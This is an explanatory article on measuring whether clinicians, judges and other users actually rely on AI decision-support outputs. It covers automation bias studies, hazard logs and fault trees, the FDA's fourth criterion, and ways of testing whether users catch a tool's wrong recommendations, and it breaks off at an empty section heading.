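# Measuring whether users rely on AI decision-support outputs in practice

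## What decision support is and what it means to rely on it

Decision support is software that gives a person advice, a score, an alert or a draft, and leaves the decision to that person. A doctor still writes the prescription, and a judge still sets bail. Organisations often treat this arrangement as a safety measure because the tool will sometimes be wrong, and a trained person can catch the mistake before it affects the patient or defendant. Whether the person catches it depends on how much the tool's output (what it shows the user about one case) influences the user's decision. Reliance is that influence, and nobody can observe it directly.

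### The forms an output takes

A recommendation names an action. In Dane County, Wisconsin, for example, a formula converts an arrestee's scores on the Public Safety Assessment, which are based on age and criminal history, into advice to the judge to either require cash bail or release the person on a signature. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses a randomised trial in which the judge saw this advice at some hearings and not at others.

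A risk score gives an estimate without recommending an action. COMPAS, a commercial product used in American courts, estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend, and the judge has to decide what to do with that estimate. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) point out in *Man and Machine* that most instruments of this kind are older statistical formulas that do not use machine learning. However, a judge can rely on a simple formula as heavily as on a complicated one.

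On three cardiology wards of an English hospital, the electronic prescribing system interrupted prescribers with pop-up warnings about possible medication problems. In *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing* (2018), Bell, Garfield and colleagues observed 199 of these alerts and found that prescribers overrode 69% of them.

Users can send, edit or discard draft text. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* reproduces a 103-word draft answering a patient about knee and elbow pain; the physician sent 59 words. Chatbot answers are even less constrained, because the user chooses the question. For example, OpenEvidence, which Martyniuk and McNeil (2026) review in *OpenEvidence*, takes a clinical question in ordinary language and returns an answer with references.

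### Reliance, and four things that resemble it

*Determinants of LLM-assisted Decision-Making* (2024) quotes a definition of reliance as "user's behavior that follows from the advice of the system". This definition is useful in a safety argument only if "follows from" means "is caused by". A user relies on an output if, without it, they would have decided differently or checked more.

Suppose a hospital group has a tool that displays a recommended drug dose for each prescription and adds a warning if it detects a reason for caution in the patient's record. Three doctors each prescribe 40 mg to a patient for whom the tool recommends 40 mg, with no warning.

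One doctor had settled on 40 mg before looking at the screen. She did not rely on the tool, because she would have written the same prescription with the same care if it had been switched off. Another doctor had meant to prescribe 60 mg but changed his mind when he saw the recommendation, which is the simplest form of reliance. The third doctor also had 40 mg in mind, but she normally checks the latest kidney results before prescribing this drug, and she skipped them because the tool showed no warning. She may have prescribed the same dose without the tool, but she still relied on it, because she would otherwise have checked the results. If they were bad and the tool had missed them, only her check could have protected the patient.

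All three cases leave the same entry in the hospital's records: 40 mg recommended, 40 mg prescribed. This match is agreement, whatever caused it. The Dane County trial shows how much agreement can arise without any influence, because the researchers knew what the formula recommended even at hearings where the judge did not see it. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 69.9% of cases where the judge did not see it and 75.5% of cases where the judge did. Showing the recommendation therefore raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, much less than the 75.5% alone might suggest. The 5.6 points are a net figure, so if seeing the advice also moved some decisions away from it, the advice changed more than 5.6 decisions in a hundred.

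Use is weaker evidence of reliance than agreement, since it means only that somebody consulted the tool. Bagla, Hanna and colleagues (2026) surveyed clinicians at one large hospital for *Patterns of AI Use in Clinical Work by Hospitalists*, and 28 of 54 respondents named OpenEvidence as the AI platform they used in clinical work. Of the 36 who used any AI tool, 26 used it to confirm a diagnosis they already suspected. Some of those consultations presumably changed nothing, while others may have led clinicians to stop looking for an alternative diagnosis a little early. A survey about use cannot distinguish between these cases.

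Trust is an attitude, which *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party, while reliance concerns what people do with the advice. People can rely on a tool they distrust. *A Survey of AI Reliance* (Eckhardt, Kühl and colleagues, 2024) gives the hypothetical example of a judge who distrusts COMPAS after a bad experience but still bases the sentence on it, either because there is no alternative or to shift some of the responsibility. *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) reports that software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms biased users' decisions, and that this could happen even when users said they mistrusted it. A questionnaire in which doctors say they are sceptical of a dosing tool is therefore poor evidence that they check its doses.

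Compliance with a rule is harder to separate from reliance, because a rule can make an output very influential. Alberdi and colleagues mention pilots, who are instructed to treat every message from the TCAS collision-warning system as genuine and respond immediately. The warning changes what the pilot does, but the pilot's reaction reveals little about how he or she judged it. A pilot who obeys the rule is not acting as a check against false alarms, because whoever made the rule chose the response in advance. Similarly, a hospital that required its doctors to accept the recommended dose could no longer count their judgement as a safeguard.

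Researchers define reliance differently. Joachim Meyer, whose terms Alberdi and colleagues adopt, uses "compliance" for acting on a warning and reserves "reliance" for taking no action because the system indicates that all is well. Under the broader causal definition, both count as reliance.

### Relying too much and too little

Over-reliance is following a wrong output that the user should have rejected. Under-reliance is rejecting or ignoring a correct output that the user should have followed. The acceptance rate alone doesn't measure either one. For example, the 69% override rate on the English wards would reflect widespread under-reliance if the alerts were appropriate, but sensible prescribing if most of them were irrelevant to the patient.

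Many studies count every accepted error as over-reliance, regardless of whether the person should have accepted the advice. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) object that this judges people by outcomes and produces contradictions. When a person using an AI tool does better than the person alone but worse than the tool alone, the person apparently should have followed the tool more often. Yet researchers who apply the usual definition to such results find that most of the loss comes from accepting the tool's wrong advice, which they count as over-reliance.

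The objection is good, and the words "should have" partly answer it. Suppose the invented dosing tool calculates from a wrong body weight. If the weight is on the screen and plainly absurd for the patient, a doctor who accepts the dose has over-relied on the tool. If the weight is only slightly wrong and nothing available to the doctor reveals it, accepting the dose is reasonable. The patient receives the wrong dose either way, so a claim that doctors catch wrong doses fails in both cases. But the remedies differ, because telling doctors to be more vigilant will not help them catch an error they cannot see.

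Automation bias, the tendency to give too much weight to a suggestion because an automated system made it, is one explanation of over-reliance. It leads users to act on wrong advice (an error of commission) or to fail to act because no advice came (an error of omission). The doctor who skipped the kidney results would have made an error of omission if those results had been bad.

In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka measured how often people miss events that an aid fails to announce and how often they follow its wrong instructions. In the study, 80 students did a simulated flight task, half of them with a monitoring aid that announced events and told them what to do. The aid stayed silent on six of 100 events. Students who had it missed 2.44 of those six on average, while students without it missed 0.18. On six other occasions the aid gave a wrong instruction, and students followed it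 3.92 times on average, although they knew that the aid was fallible and that their gauges were always right. Although the aid led to these errors, students who had it performed better overall, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68 for those without it.

The same pattern appears in prescribing. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, gave 120 medical students simulated cases, each containing one prescribing error. Students missed the error in 8.3% of cases with correct alerts, 49.1% with no alert system, and 77.8% when the system was running but failed to flag the error. When the system flagged a safe drug, students left it out 64.3% of the time.

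Alberdi and colleagues warn against interpreting any of this as laziness. If a tool rarely misses anything, a user who searches less carefully when it gives no prompt is responding sensibly to experience, but will still miss the case that the tool misses. Some errors also occur without over-reliance, for example when many false prompts take up the time a user needed for searching.

### The decision that nobody observes

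In the prescribing experiment, students working without a tool missed about half the errors (49.1%). Counting all the errors people miss when a tool gives no alert therefore overstates how many they missed because of its silence. Measuring the difference requires a comparison group, which a working hospital doesn't have unless somebody sets one up.

Lehner and Yeo (2025), in *When is using AI the rational choice?*, define the AI as having caused a decision if the user would have decided differently without it in that instance. They illustrate this with made-up figures for cancer screening. Scaled to 1,000 patients, clinicians using the AI miss 40 cancers, 10 of which they would have found without it. The AI also leads them to find 25 cancers they would otherwise have missed. Even if a clinic keeps excellent records of its aided decisions and eventually learns who had cancer, it can count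 the 40 missed cancers but can't tell how many of them it would have found without the AI.

Statisticians describe each case as having two potential decisions, one with the output and one without it. Only one of them ever happens. The several competing measures of reliance are largely different ways of dealing with the missing decision. Some researchers ask people to commit to an answer before they see the advice, which gives something close to the missing decision but also changes the way they work. Asking people afterwards what they would have decided is worse. Lehner and Yeo expect hindsight bias to distort such accounts, because once an error is known, experts will feel sure that they would have caught it on their own.

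Measuring over-reliance and under-reliance also requires knowing which decision was right, and often nobody knows that at the time. The Dane County judge decides before anyone can learn whether the arrestee will return to court. If the judge requires cash bail, nobody will ever learn what the arrestee would have done after release on a signature. A patient's outcome doesn't show whether a dose was right either, since a patient can deteriorate on the correct dose and recover on a poor one. Evaluators therefore use a reference answer, the best available judgement of what the right decision was, and their results are no better than that judgement. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* notes that for personal or moral advice there may be no single correct answer.

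Reliance on chatbots is even harder to measure because it is less clear what the decision is and when the user makes it. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that the standard methods assume one piece of advice and one moment of accepting or rejecting it. In a long exchange, the chatbot may have shaped how the user framed the question several turns before it offered anything like a recommendation.

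### Where the research comes from

Research on reliance began with operators of automated systems, especially pilots and industrial control room staff. The term "automation bias" comes from research on pilots in a simulated cockpit. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley introduced the terms "misuse" for over-reliance on automation and "disuse" for neglect of it. Separate psychological research on how people take advice from one another supplied the design in which a person answers, receives advice and answers again. Experiments on AI advice borrowed from both areas of research and, according to Ibrahim and colleagues, became much more common from about 2020.

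Most of this work takes place in laboratories or online, with people who do not do the job in question. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance, of which 20 used novices and seven used a simulated AI. Wrong suggestions can mislead experts too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. But the AI was a sham, and 12 of its last 40 suggestions were wrong. A real clinic might well stop following an AI that was wrong that often.

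In studies of real work, people often seem to take less notice of the tool. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and that judges often override them. According to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, clinicians in live trials of drafted replies to patients seldom used the drafts and edited nearly all of those they did use. Lyell's students accepted almost two thirds of the false alerts in the simulation, while the prescribers whom Bell and colleagues studied dismissed more than two thirds of all the alerts they saw. These figures measure different things, so they don't conflict, but no one could have predicted the second from the first. A hospital that wants to know what its own doctors do with a recommended dose has to measure it there.

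## Writing down what the safety analysis assumes about users

Before a hospital can measure whether its doctors catch wrong doses, somebody has to write down what the safety analysis assumes they will catch and how often. A statement such as "The clinician remains responsible for the prescription" doesn't help, because it is true whether doctors catch every wrong dose or none.

### Why testing the software is not enough

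A dosing tool affects the patient only through what the doctor does after reading its output, so a developer can test every line of code and still not know how many patients will receive a wrong dose.

Starting in 1992, Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave defined this gap precisely in a series of papers on requirements engineering, the study of how to work out what software has to achieve. Zave describes "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering" (1997) as the paper that sets out the mature framework. In this framework, a requirement describes the world as the customer wants it to be, and a specification describes behaviour that programmers can build into the machine. Domain assumptions connect the two. *Terminology*, a set of University of Waterloo course notes based on the 1997 paper, defines them as statements about the environment as it would be "without or in spite of the machine".

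*Gathering Requirements*, a chapter of Kästner's textbook *Machine Learning in Production* (2025), writes the relation like this:

ASM ∧ SPEC ⊨ REQ

ASM stands for the assumptions, SPEC for the specification and REQ for the requirement. The symbol ∧ means "and", while ⊨ means that the right side must hold whenever the left side holds. The code must also do what the specification describes, which is a separate condition. Kästner observes that engineers spend most of their effort on that condition, although wrong assumptions are the more pressing problem in almost every discussion of safety.

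We can apply the formula to the hypothetical hospital group's dosing tool, which makes 100,000 recommendations a year. Of these, 2%, or 2,000, are dangerously wrong.

- **REQ:** No more than 100 patients a year receive a dangerously wrong dose that the tool recommended.
- **SPEC:** For each prescription, the tool displays the dose that its formula gives for the age, weight and latest kidney result in the patient's record.
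- **ASM:** The records are accurate enough, and the formula suits enough patients, that at least 98% of the recommendations are safe. Doctors notice and do not act on at least 95% of the dangerous ones.

With these assumptions, 100 of the 2,000 wrong doses (5%) reach patients each year. If doctors catch only 60%, 800 reach patients, even though the software is the same and still meets its specification. Each percentage point drop in the catch rate lets 20 more wrong doses a year through. To get back to 100 at a 60% catch rate, the developer would have to reduce the tool's error rate from 2% to 0.25%.

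Kästner's example of a false assumption is Lufthansa Flight 2904, which overran a runway in Warsaw in 1993. The plane's software had to keep the thrust reversers, which slow a plane after landing, from engaging in the air. Its designers assumed that a plane on the ground would have at least 6.3 tons of weight on each landing gear or wheels turning faster than 72 knots. On a wet runway in strong wind, neither was true for several seconds after touchdown, so the software followed its specification and blocked the reversers.

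Boeing's hazard assessments for the 737 MAX relied on assumptions about how pilots would recognise and respond to unintended activation of MCAS, an automatic flight-control function. After two fatal crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reviewed these assumptions in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*. The NTSB was concerned that the pilots in the crashes had not responded as Boeing assumed. It also noted that official guidance let manufacturers make such assumptions without clear direction on how several simultaneous alerts might affect pilots, and it called for better methods of validating them. MCAS moved the controls itself, so it was not decision support, but its safety assessment depended on a human response, as the dosing tool's does.

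Assumptions about users are also less stable than assumptions about wheels. Doctors may check doses less carefully because the hospital has installed a dosing tool, whereas fitting a sensor to an aeroplane's wheels does not make them turn more slowly. How doctors behave with the tool is therefore not a fact that holds "without or in spite of the machine". Kästner describes a similar problem with a smartwatch that detects falls. After a few false alarms, wearers may take it off for gardening, and the assumption that they always wear it is no longer true.

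### What the analysis expects of users

When people call a human a safeguard, they usually mean that users catch wrong outputs. A safety analysis generally depends on two other assumptions.

One assumption is that users act on correct outputs. If the dosing tool correctly warns that a patient's kidneys are failing but the doctor dismisses the warning, it does not protect the patient. The lecture slides *Gathering Requirements* (Kang and Kästner, 2023) give the example of a car's lane-keeping system, whose designers have to assume something about how drivers respond to its warnings.

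The other assumption is that users stay within the intended use. A doctor violates it by using an adult dosing tool for a child, or by using a tool for a purpose its designers ruled out. The second kind of misuse can happen with breast-screening software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, studied a product that was meant only to draw attention to features a reader might overlook. Users were emphatically told not to treat it as a diagnostic system, and the marks appeared on low-resolution copies of the films to reinforce the message. According to Alberdi and colleagues, the procedure also prohibited readers who had already decided to recall a patient from changing that decision after seeing the marks. Doing so would treat the absence of a mark as evidence that the patient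 was healthy, which the software was never designed to provide.

A change that makes one of these assumptions more likely to hold can make another less likely. A more sensitive warning tool, for example, misses fewer targets but usually gives more false prompts, which Alberdi and colleagues warn use up users' searching time. In the invented hospital, extra warnings might help doctors catch some wrong doses but also lead them to dismiss other warnings, including correct ones. Since 98,000 of the 100,000 recommendations are safe, telling doctors to doubt every one will lead some of them to replace a safe dose with a worse one.

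Even making the tool more accurate may not make patients safer. Suppose an update halves the dangerous recommendations from 2,000 to 1,000, and doctors who now see fewer mistakes catch 90% of them instead of 95%. Then 100 wrong doses still reach patients. Strigini and colleagues expect this kind of adaptation in general but doubt that it would always happen in breast screening, where cancers are so rare that readers might never notice that the software had started to miss fewer of them. The hospital therefore can't infer the new catch rate from the old one and has to check the assumption again after an update.

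### Where the assumption sits in the safety documents

A hazard log is a table that lists each way a system could cause harm, its risk rating, and the controls that reduce the risk. In England, suppliers of health software follow a standard called DCB0129, and hospitals that deploy the software follow a companion standard, DCB0160. The NHS's *DCB standards vs ISO 14971* lists a hazard log and a clinical safety case report among the documents that DCB0129 requires. Both standards may change, since the NHS's *Clinical Risk Management* page invited proposals for improving them until 11 September 2026.

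A hazard log is likely to record the assumption about users as a control, such as "clinician reviews dose". The NHS template has columns headed "Initial Clinical Risk" and "Existing Controls", and Safehand's *Review of the DCB 0129 0160 standards part 6* reports that people interpret these terms in many different ways. For a decision-support tool, an analyst who counts the doctor's review as an existing control may rate the initial risk as "low" because they have already assumed that the review works. Readers of the log then can't see how dangerous the tool would be if doctors caught only 60% of its errors.

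The assumption can also pass from one organisation to another. NHS guidance advises hospitals to ask for the supplier's safety case report, partly to find any "transferred risk control measures", which the supplier leaves to the hospital to implement. "Doctors must check every recommended dose" could easily be one. The supplier's claim then depends on behaviour that only the hospital can observe, and the hospital may not realise that the claim depends on a catch rate of 95%. NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?* includes hazard workshops among the usual risk management activities, and these are a good time to raise the assumption, especially if some of the doctors who will use the tool attend.

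A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. The British nuclear industry adopted the method in 1965 after the Windscale fire, and researchers have since applied it to medical AI, including the AI Clinician, which recommends treatment for sepsis. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) observes that organisations that have partly automated tasks such as diagnosis have usually relied on human oversight as a central safeguard. The paper's template puts oversight in the argument about the whole system, alongside controls such as redundancy and monitoring, and calls for evidence that each control is suitable.

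Many safety cases are diagrams in which each claim needs evidence beneath it, while the reader accepts assumptions as true. If the author enters "Doctors catch 95% of dangerous recommendations" as an assumption, the argument is complete without anybody testing it. The statement belongs among the claims, because there are specific reasons why it might be false. Habli and colleagues mention one, a workplace culture in which staff don't feel safe disagreeing with the AI.

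A fault tree makes the assumption easiest to see because the assumption appears in it as a number. The tree starts with the harm at the top and branches down into its causes. For the invented dosing tool, the harm is that a patient receives a dangerous dose recommended by the tool. Its two causes are joined by an AND because both must occur: the tool recommends a dangerous dose, and the doctor fails to catch it.

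### The chance of a miss when the tool is wrong

The probability of the harm is the probability of a wrong recommendation multiplied by the probability that the doctor misses it, given that it is wrong:

P(harm) = P(wrong) × P(miss | wrong)

In the invented example this is 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001, or 100 cases in 100,000. The vertical bar, which means "given", is easy to overlook. An analyst who has no data on how doctors respond to the tool's errors may use a general figure instead, perhaps from an audit in which doctors overlooked 5% of ordinary dosing errors. That is valid only if doctors are no more likely to miss the tool's errors than ordinary ones.

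Doctors are often more likely to miss an error when the information that misled the tool also misleads them, which makes them a poor check on those errors. Suppose a tool makes 2,000 dangerous recommendations. Half are obvious errors, such as ten times the normal dose, and half are subtle errors caused by an out-of-date kidney result in the patient's record. If doctors catch 95% of the obvious errors and 25% of the subtle ones, they miss 50 obvious errors and 750 subtle ones, for an overall catch rate of 60%. A hospital that had measured the 95% catch rate on obvious errors alone would have expected doctors to miss 100 errors instead of 800.

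Strigini and colleagues worked through this problem for breast screening. If software and reader search a film separately, the probability that both miss a cancer is the product of their individual miss rates plus a covariance. This extra term is positive when the cancers that are hard for one tend to be hard for the other, and zero only when the two fail independently. Because the software may also influence the reader, they went on to a more general model that gives the reader one miss rate for cases where the software succeeds and another for cases where it fails. They illustrated it with made-up values of a realistic size:

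| Type of cancer | Share of cancers in practice | Software misses | Reader misses if software finds it | Reader misses if software misses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 7% | 14% | 18% |
| Difficult | 10% | 41% | 40% | 90% |

With these values, the reader misses about 19% of all cancers but about 46% of those that the software misses. The software misses 10.4% of all cancers, so 4.8% are missed by both. An analyst who multiplied 10.4% by the reader's overall miss rate would get only about 2%.

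Part of the difference comes from the mix of cases, because difficult cancers make up only 10% of the total but 39% of those that the software misses. The rest arises because the reader does worse on both types of cancer when the software has failed (last two columns). This may be over-reliance, but Strigini and colleagues caution that each type may contain easier and harder cases, so readers could fail on the same cases as the software even if they ignored it. The 46% belongs in the fault tree whatever the cause, but the remedy depends on which explanation is right.

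The miss rate also depends on which cases arrive. Strigini and colleagues describe a trial in which 20% of the cancers are difficult, instead of 10%. If every other number in the table stays the same, readers in the trial miss 61% of the cancers that the software misses, compared with 46% in practice. A catch rate therefore depends on both the users and the mix of errors, and is incomplete if quoted without the mix.

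In the same model, improving the software helps more on difficult cancers than on easy ones. Cutting the software's misses on easy cancers by 90% lowers the readers' overall miss rate only from 18.9% to 18.7%, because readers find most of those cancers anyway. The same cut on difficult cancers lowers the overall rate to 17.1%, even though difficult cancers are much rarer.

### The FDA's fourth criterion

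American regulation contains an official assumption about users. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded decision-support software that meets four criteria from the legal definition of a medical device, and so from the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) device rules. *Clinical Decision Support Software*, nonbinding guidance that FDA issued on 29 January 2026, explains how the agency interprets the criteria.

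Under the fourth criterion, the maker must intend the software to let clinicians review the basis of a recommendation for themselves, so that they do not rely primarily on it when diagnosing or treating a patient. The FDA considers that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions does not meet this criterion, because clinicians are unlikely to have time for this review. Software that raises an alarm for sepsis or stroke therefore remains a device. For other software, the FDA recommends that makers identify the intended users and patients, list the inputs, and explain in plain language how they developed and validated the algorithm. It also recommends that the output alert the clinician to problems with the patient's data, such as missing values.

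This is a test of intent and design. One of the FDA's examples is software that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, using an algorithm trained on 100,000 cases. It fails the fourth criterion because its maker doesn't adequately disclose the inputs, gives too little detail about the data behind the algorithm, and doesn't show which variables influenced the recommendation. The FDA doesn't consider whether clinicians would read this information if they had it. It describes the clinician as "expected to have sufficient time and training" to assess the underlying studies, which is itself an assumption about users.

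The FDA guidance says developers may need usability testing "in some cases" to find out whether their design meets the criterion, but it doesn't specify which cases or what result would count as a failure. The fourth criterion mostly concerns SPEC, meaning what the screen and the labelling provide, and leaves the matching part of ASM, how doctors use that information, as an expectation. A dosing tool could display its inputs and reasoning perfectly, and a doctor writing the fortieth prescription of a shift could still accept the dose without looking at them. The criterion determines whether software counts as a device, so a hospital can't use it as evidence that doctors catch wrong doses.

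In *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), the law firm Cooley calls the FDA's concern about automation bias controversial, because physicians make urgent decisions all the time and the agency supports the concern with a single paper from 2004. This is a fair criticism of the FDA's claim that urgency makes automation bias worse, for which the FDA cites only that paper, on time-critical decision support. It is less convincing against the general concern, since a 2017 experiment by Lyell and colleagues found automation bias in prescribing.

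### Making "the clinician remains responsible" testable

Responsibility determines who answers for a wrong dose after it has happened. A safety analysis needs a prediction about what doctors will do beforehand, and the prediction has to be specific enough to turn out false. The hospital can get there by settling seven points:

| Point to settle | Invented dosing tool |
|---|---|
| Users | All doctors who prescribe with the tool, including trainees and temporary staff |
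| Outputs | Recommended doses that two pharmacists, working from the full record, judge to be dangerous |
| Action | The doctor changes the dose or cancels the prescription |
| Rate | At least 95% of these recommendations |
| Time | Before the doctor signs the prescription |
| Conditions | Normal workload, day and night, with the mix of obvious and subtle errors that the tool really makes |
| Refuting result | Ten or more misses in a test with 100 dangerous recommendations |

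The catch rate that the analysis assumes should be calculated from the harm the hospital will accept. If the hospital accepts at most 100 wrong doses out of 2,000 dangerous recommendations, doctors have to catch at least 95%, whether or not that seems realistic. If analysts start with a catch rate that sounds plausible and calculate the harm afterwards, they can too easily choose the rate that gives an acceptable answer.

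The action must be something an observer can recognise. "Reviews the recommendation" is too vague, because it describes both a doctor who glances at the dose and one who recalculates it. The time must be stated because a pharmacist might stop a wrong dose after the doctor has signed. That would protect the patient, but it is a separate safeguard with its own success rate, and the hospital should not credit the doctor with it. The conditions must be stated so that the hospital does not test alert volunteers on a quiet afternoon and apply the result to the night shift.

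The full statement is: "When the tool recommends a dose that two pharmacists judge to be dangerous, the prescribing doctor changes it or cancels the prescription before signing in at least 95% of cases, under normal workload, by day and by night." Unlike the sentence about responsibility, this statement can be tested against what doctors do.

If doctors catch 95% of dangerous recommendations, a test with 100 such recommendations will produce five misses on average, and ten or more less than 3% of the time. Ten misses would therefore be good grounds for rejecting the 95% claim. Nine would not meet that threshold, but they would hardly support the claim either, since a catch rate of 91% would let 180 wrong doses a year through. To be similarly confident that the true rate is at least 95%, the hospital would need to see no more than one miss in 100. Anything from two to nine misses would leave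 the question open and call for a larger test. These thresholds assume that the 100 results are independent, which they won't be if a few doctors handle most of the cases. The hospital should fix the thresholds before the test so that the results can't influence them.

The other two assumptions need their own statements. The hospital has to decide how often doctors must follow correct recommendations or choose another equally safe dose. The statement about intended use can be much simpler. If the tool is for adults only, the statement is that no doctor uses it to choose a dose for a child, and a single case would refute it.

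## Checking the assumption against how the work is done

The invented hospital can test its assumption that the prescribing doctor catches at least 95% of dangerous recommendations, by day and by night. A proper test may take months, but a few days of watching doctors work can be enough to rule out some assumptions, because they describe behaviour that the job makes impossible. This kind of study, called domain analysis, covers the work, the users, and the users' information, time limits and incentives. The hospital can do most of it before the tool arrives.

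### Four ways of studying the work

Observation usually comes first, because written procedures describe how managers expect people to work. An observer follows doctors through ordinary shifts, including nights, and notes what they look at before signing, who interrupts them and who really makes the decision. Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, observed intensive care teams before showing anyone an AI tool for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Two researchers joined the morning rounds of six teams in four hospitals. A team of four to ten people typically saw five to ten patients in two hours. Nurses and trainees reported on each patient and proposed a plan, the group discussed it, and a senior clinician approved it. An assumption about what "the doctor" does with an output is hard to apply there, because a trainee might read the output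 and a senior colleague who never saw it approve the dose.

Hierarchical task analysis breaks a goal into steps and adds a plan, which states the order of the steps and the conditions under which people do them. For the invented dosing tool, the goal is to prescribe a safe dose, and the steps might be:

1. Open the patient's record and choose the drug.
2. Read the recommended dose.
3. Check the weight, the date of the latest kidney result and the other medicines.
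4. Sign the prescription.

Plan: do steps 1, 2 and 4 every time, and step 3 only if the dose looks unusual.

If this is what doctors do, they can catch a wrong dose only when it looks unusual. The analyst then takes each error the tool could make and looks for the step where a doctor would notice it. If there is no such step, the error will get through however careful the doctor is.

Cognitive task analysis studies judgements, which an observer can't see. An interviewer asks an experienced doctor to review a real case, such as a dose she rejected, and to explain what she noticed, what she had expected and what would have changed her mind. Alternatively, doctors think aloud while they decide. Sivaraman and colleagues asked 25 doctors in specialist training to do this for four difficult sepsis cases, three of them with AI information on the screen. In one case, every version of the AI display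 mentioned diuretics, which remove excess fluid. Of the 19 doctors who saw a display, 12 considered starting diuretics, and nine of those prescribed them. Only one of the six doctors without the AI considered them, so merely mentioning a treatment can lead a doctor to consider it.

When checking a user assumption, the most useful thing to get from these interviews is a list of the cues that make a dose look wrong. Ten times the normal dose is a strong cue, but a dose that the tool calculated from last month's kidney result may look normal. Interviews are a less reliable way to learn how much a tool influences people. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) found no correlation between how useful doctors said an AI's explanations were and how closely they followed its advice.

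Work domain analysis maps the goals and constraints that apply no matter what order people work in. Suppose the invented hospital's laboratory returns kidney results at 11 a.m., doctors write most prescriptions on the 9 a.m. round, and managers want all discharge prescriptions signed by noon. Doctors on the round can't check a dose against that day's result, and the noon target discourages them from waiting for it. A task analysis could easily miss both problems, because neither the laboratory's timetable nor the target is a step in writing a prescription.

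### Whether checking is possible at all

Whether a user could catch the tool's errors depends on the answers to six questions. The right-hand column gives answers from the invented hospital that would undermine its assumption.

| Question | An answer that would undermine the assumption |
|---|---|
| Does the doctor have information independent of the tool? | The tool and the doctor both read the same wrong weight in the record |
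| Does she have time to use it? | She has 30 free minutes for two hours of checks |
| Does she have the skill to recognise the error? | She is a trainee who has never prescribed this drug |
| Does she have the authority to disagree? | Only a consultant may change a recommended dose, and none is on site at night |
| Does she have a reason to disagree? | Changing a dose takes a written justification, while accepting it takes one click |
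| Does the output arrive while the decision is still open? | The dose appears after the ward round has agreed on a plan |

It is easy to overestimate how independent a check is. A doctor who opens a second screen to confirm a patient's weight has not independently verified it if both screens draw on the same record. The patient and a nurse who weighed him that morning are independent sources.

The timing of the output affects different assumptions in opposite ways. Sivaraman and colleagues point to theories that experienced clinicians recognise a familiar pattern and evaluate one plan at a time. A second opinion may have little effect if it arrives after they have made up their minds, which would weaken the assumption that doctors act on correct warnings. But a doctor who has already chosen a dose can compare it with the tool's, which ought to help her notice when the tool's dose is wrong.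 If the hospital shows the output earlier, doctors may act on more correct warnings but catch fewer of the tool's errors. Such effects are hard to foresee from an office. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya, also found workflow problems when it introduced an AI tool.

### A time budget

Time is the easiest of the six to put into numbers. Suppose a doctor at the invented hospital receives 80 recommendations in a shift and needs 90 seconds to check one properly. Checking them all would take two hours. If observation shows she has 30 minutes free for this, she can check at most 20. She will check fewer if the free minutes come at the wrong times, since she has to check each dose before she signs for it.

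Ninety seconds is a reasonable guess for a check at a computer. In the experiment by Nagendran and colleagues, intensive care doctors took about 80 seconds to read a patient's details on a screen and prescribe two drugs. Doctors need longer when they have to gather the information themselves. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) reports a mean of 5.4 minutes per patient in a simulated ward with a mannequin and a paper chart. Both figures cover a whole decision, so a check alone may be quicker. But if each check took 5.4 minutes, the invented doctor could finish only five in the half hour.

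If she picks her 20 cases at random and never misses an error in a case she checks, her catch rate is 25%. She can reach 95% only if at least 95% of the dangerous recommendations look suspicious enough at a glance for her to check them. An average shift contains 1.6 dangerous recommendations, so her 20 checks can also include about 18 safe doses that look suspicious.

That is a new claim, and it is doubtful because half of the tool's dangerous recommendations are subtle errors caused by an out-of-date kidney result. Suppose a glance reveals 95% of the obvious errors and none of the subtle ones. The doctor will then catch a subtle error only if it is among the quarter of cases she checks, so her overall catch rate is about 60% instead of 95%. The hospital could test the claim with little effort by showing doctors a set of recommendations for a few seconds each and asking which ones they would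 look into.

The error rate also affects whether she has a reason to check. At 2%, 20 random checks per shift find an average of 0.4 dangerous doses, or one for every 75 minutes of checking. A doctor with patients waiting may reasonably decide to spend her time elsewhere, even though the safety analysis depends on her checking.

A time budget can also help identify fixes. To check all 80 recommendations in 30 minutes, the doctor could spend at most 22.5 seconds on each. Displaying the patient's weight and the date of the kidney result beside the dose might make it possible to check for those two errors in that time. The hospital could also assign the checks to a pharmacist, who would need her own time budget. The FDA keeps software for urgent decisions under its device rules because time is short, but routine work can leave just as little time.

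### A dispute about seconds per target

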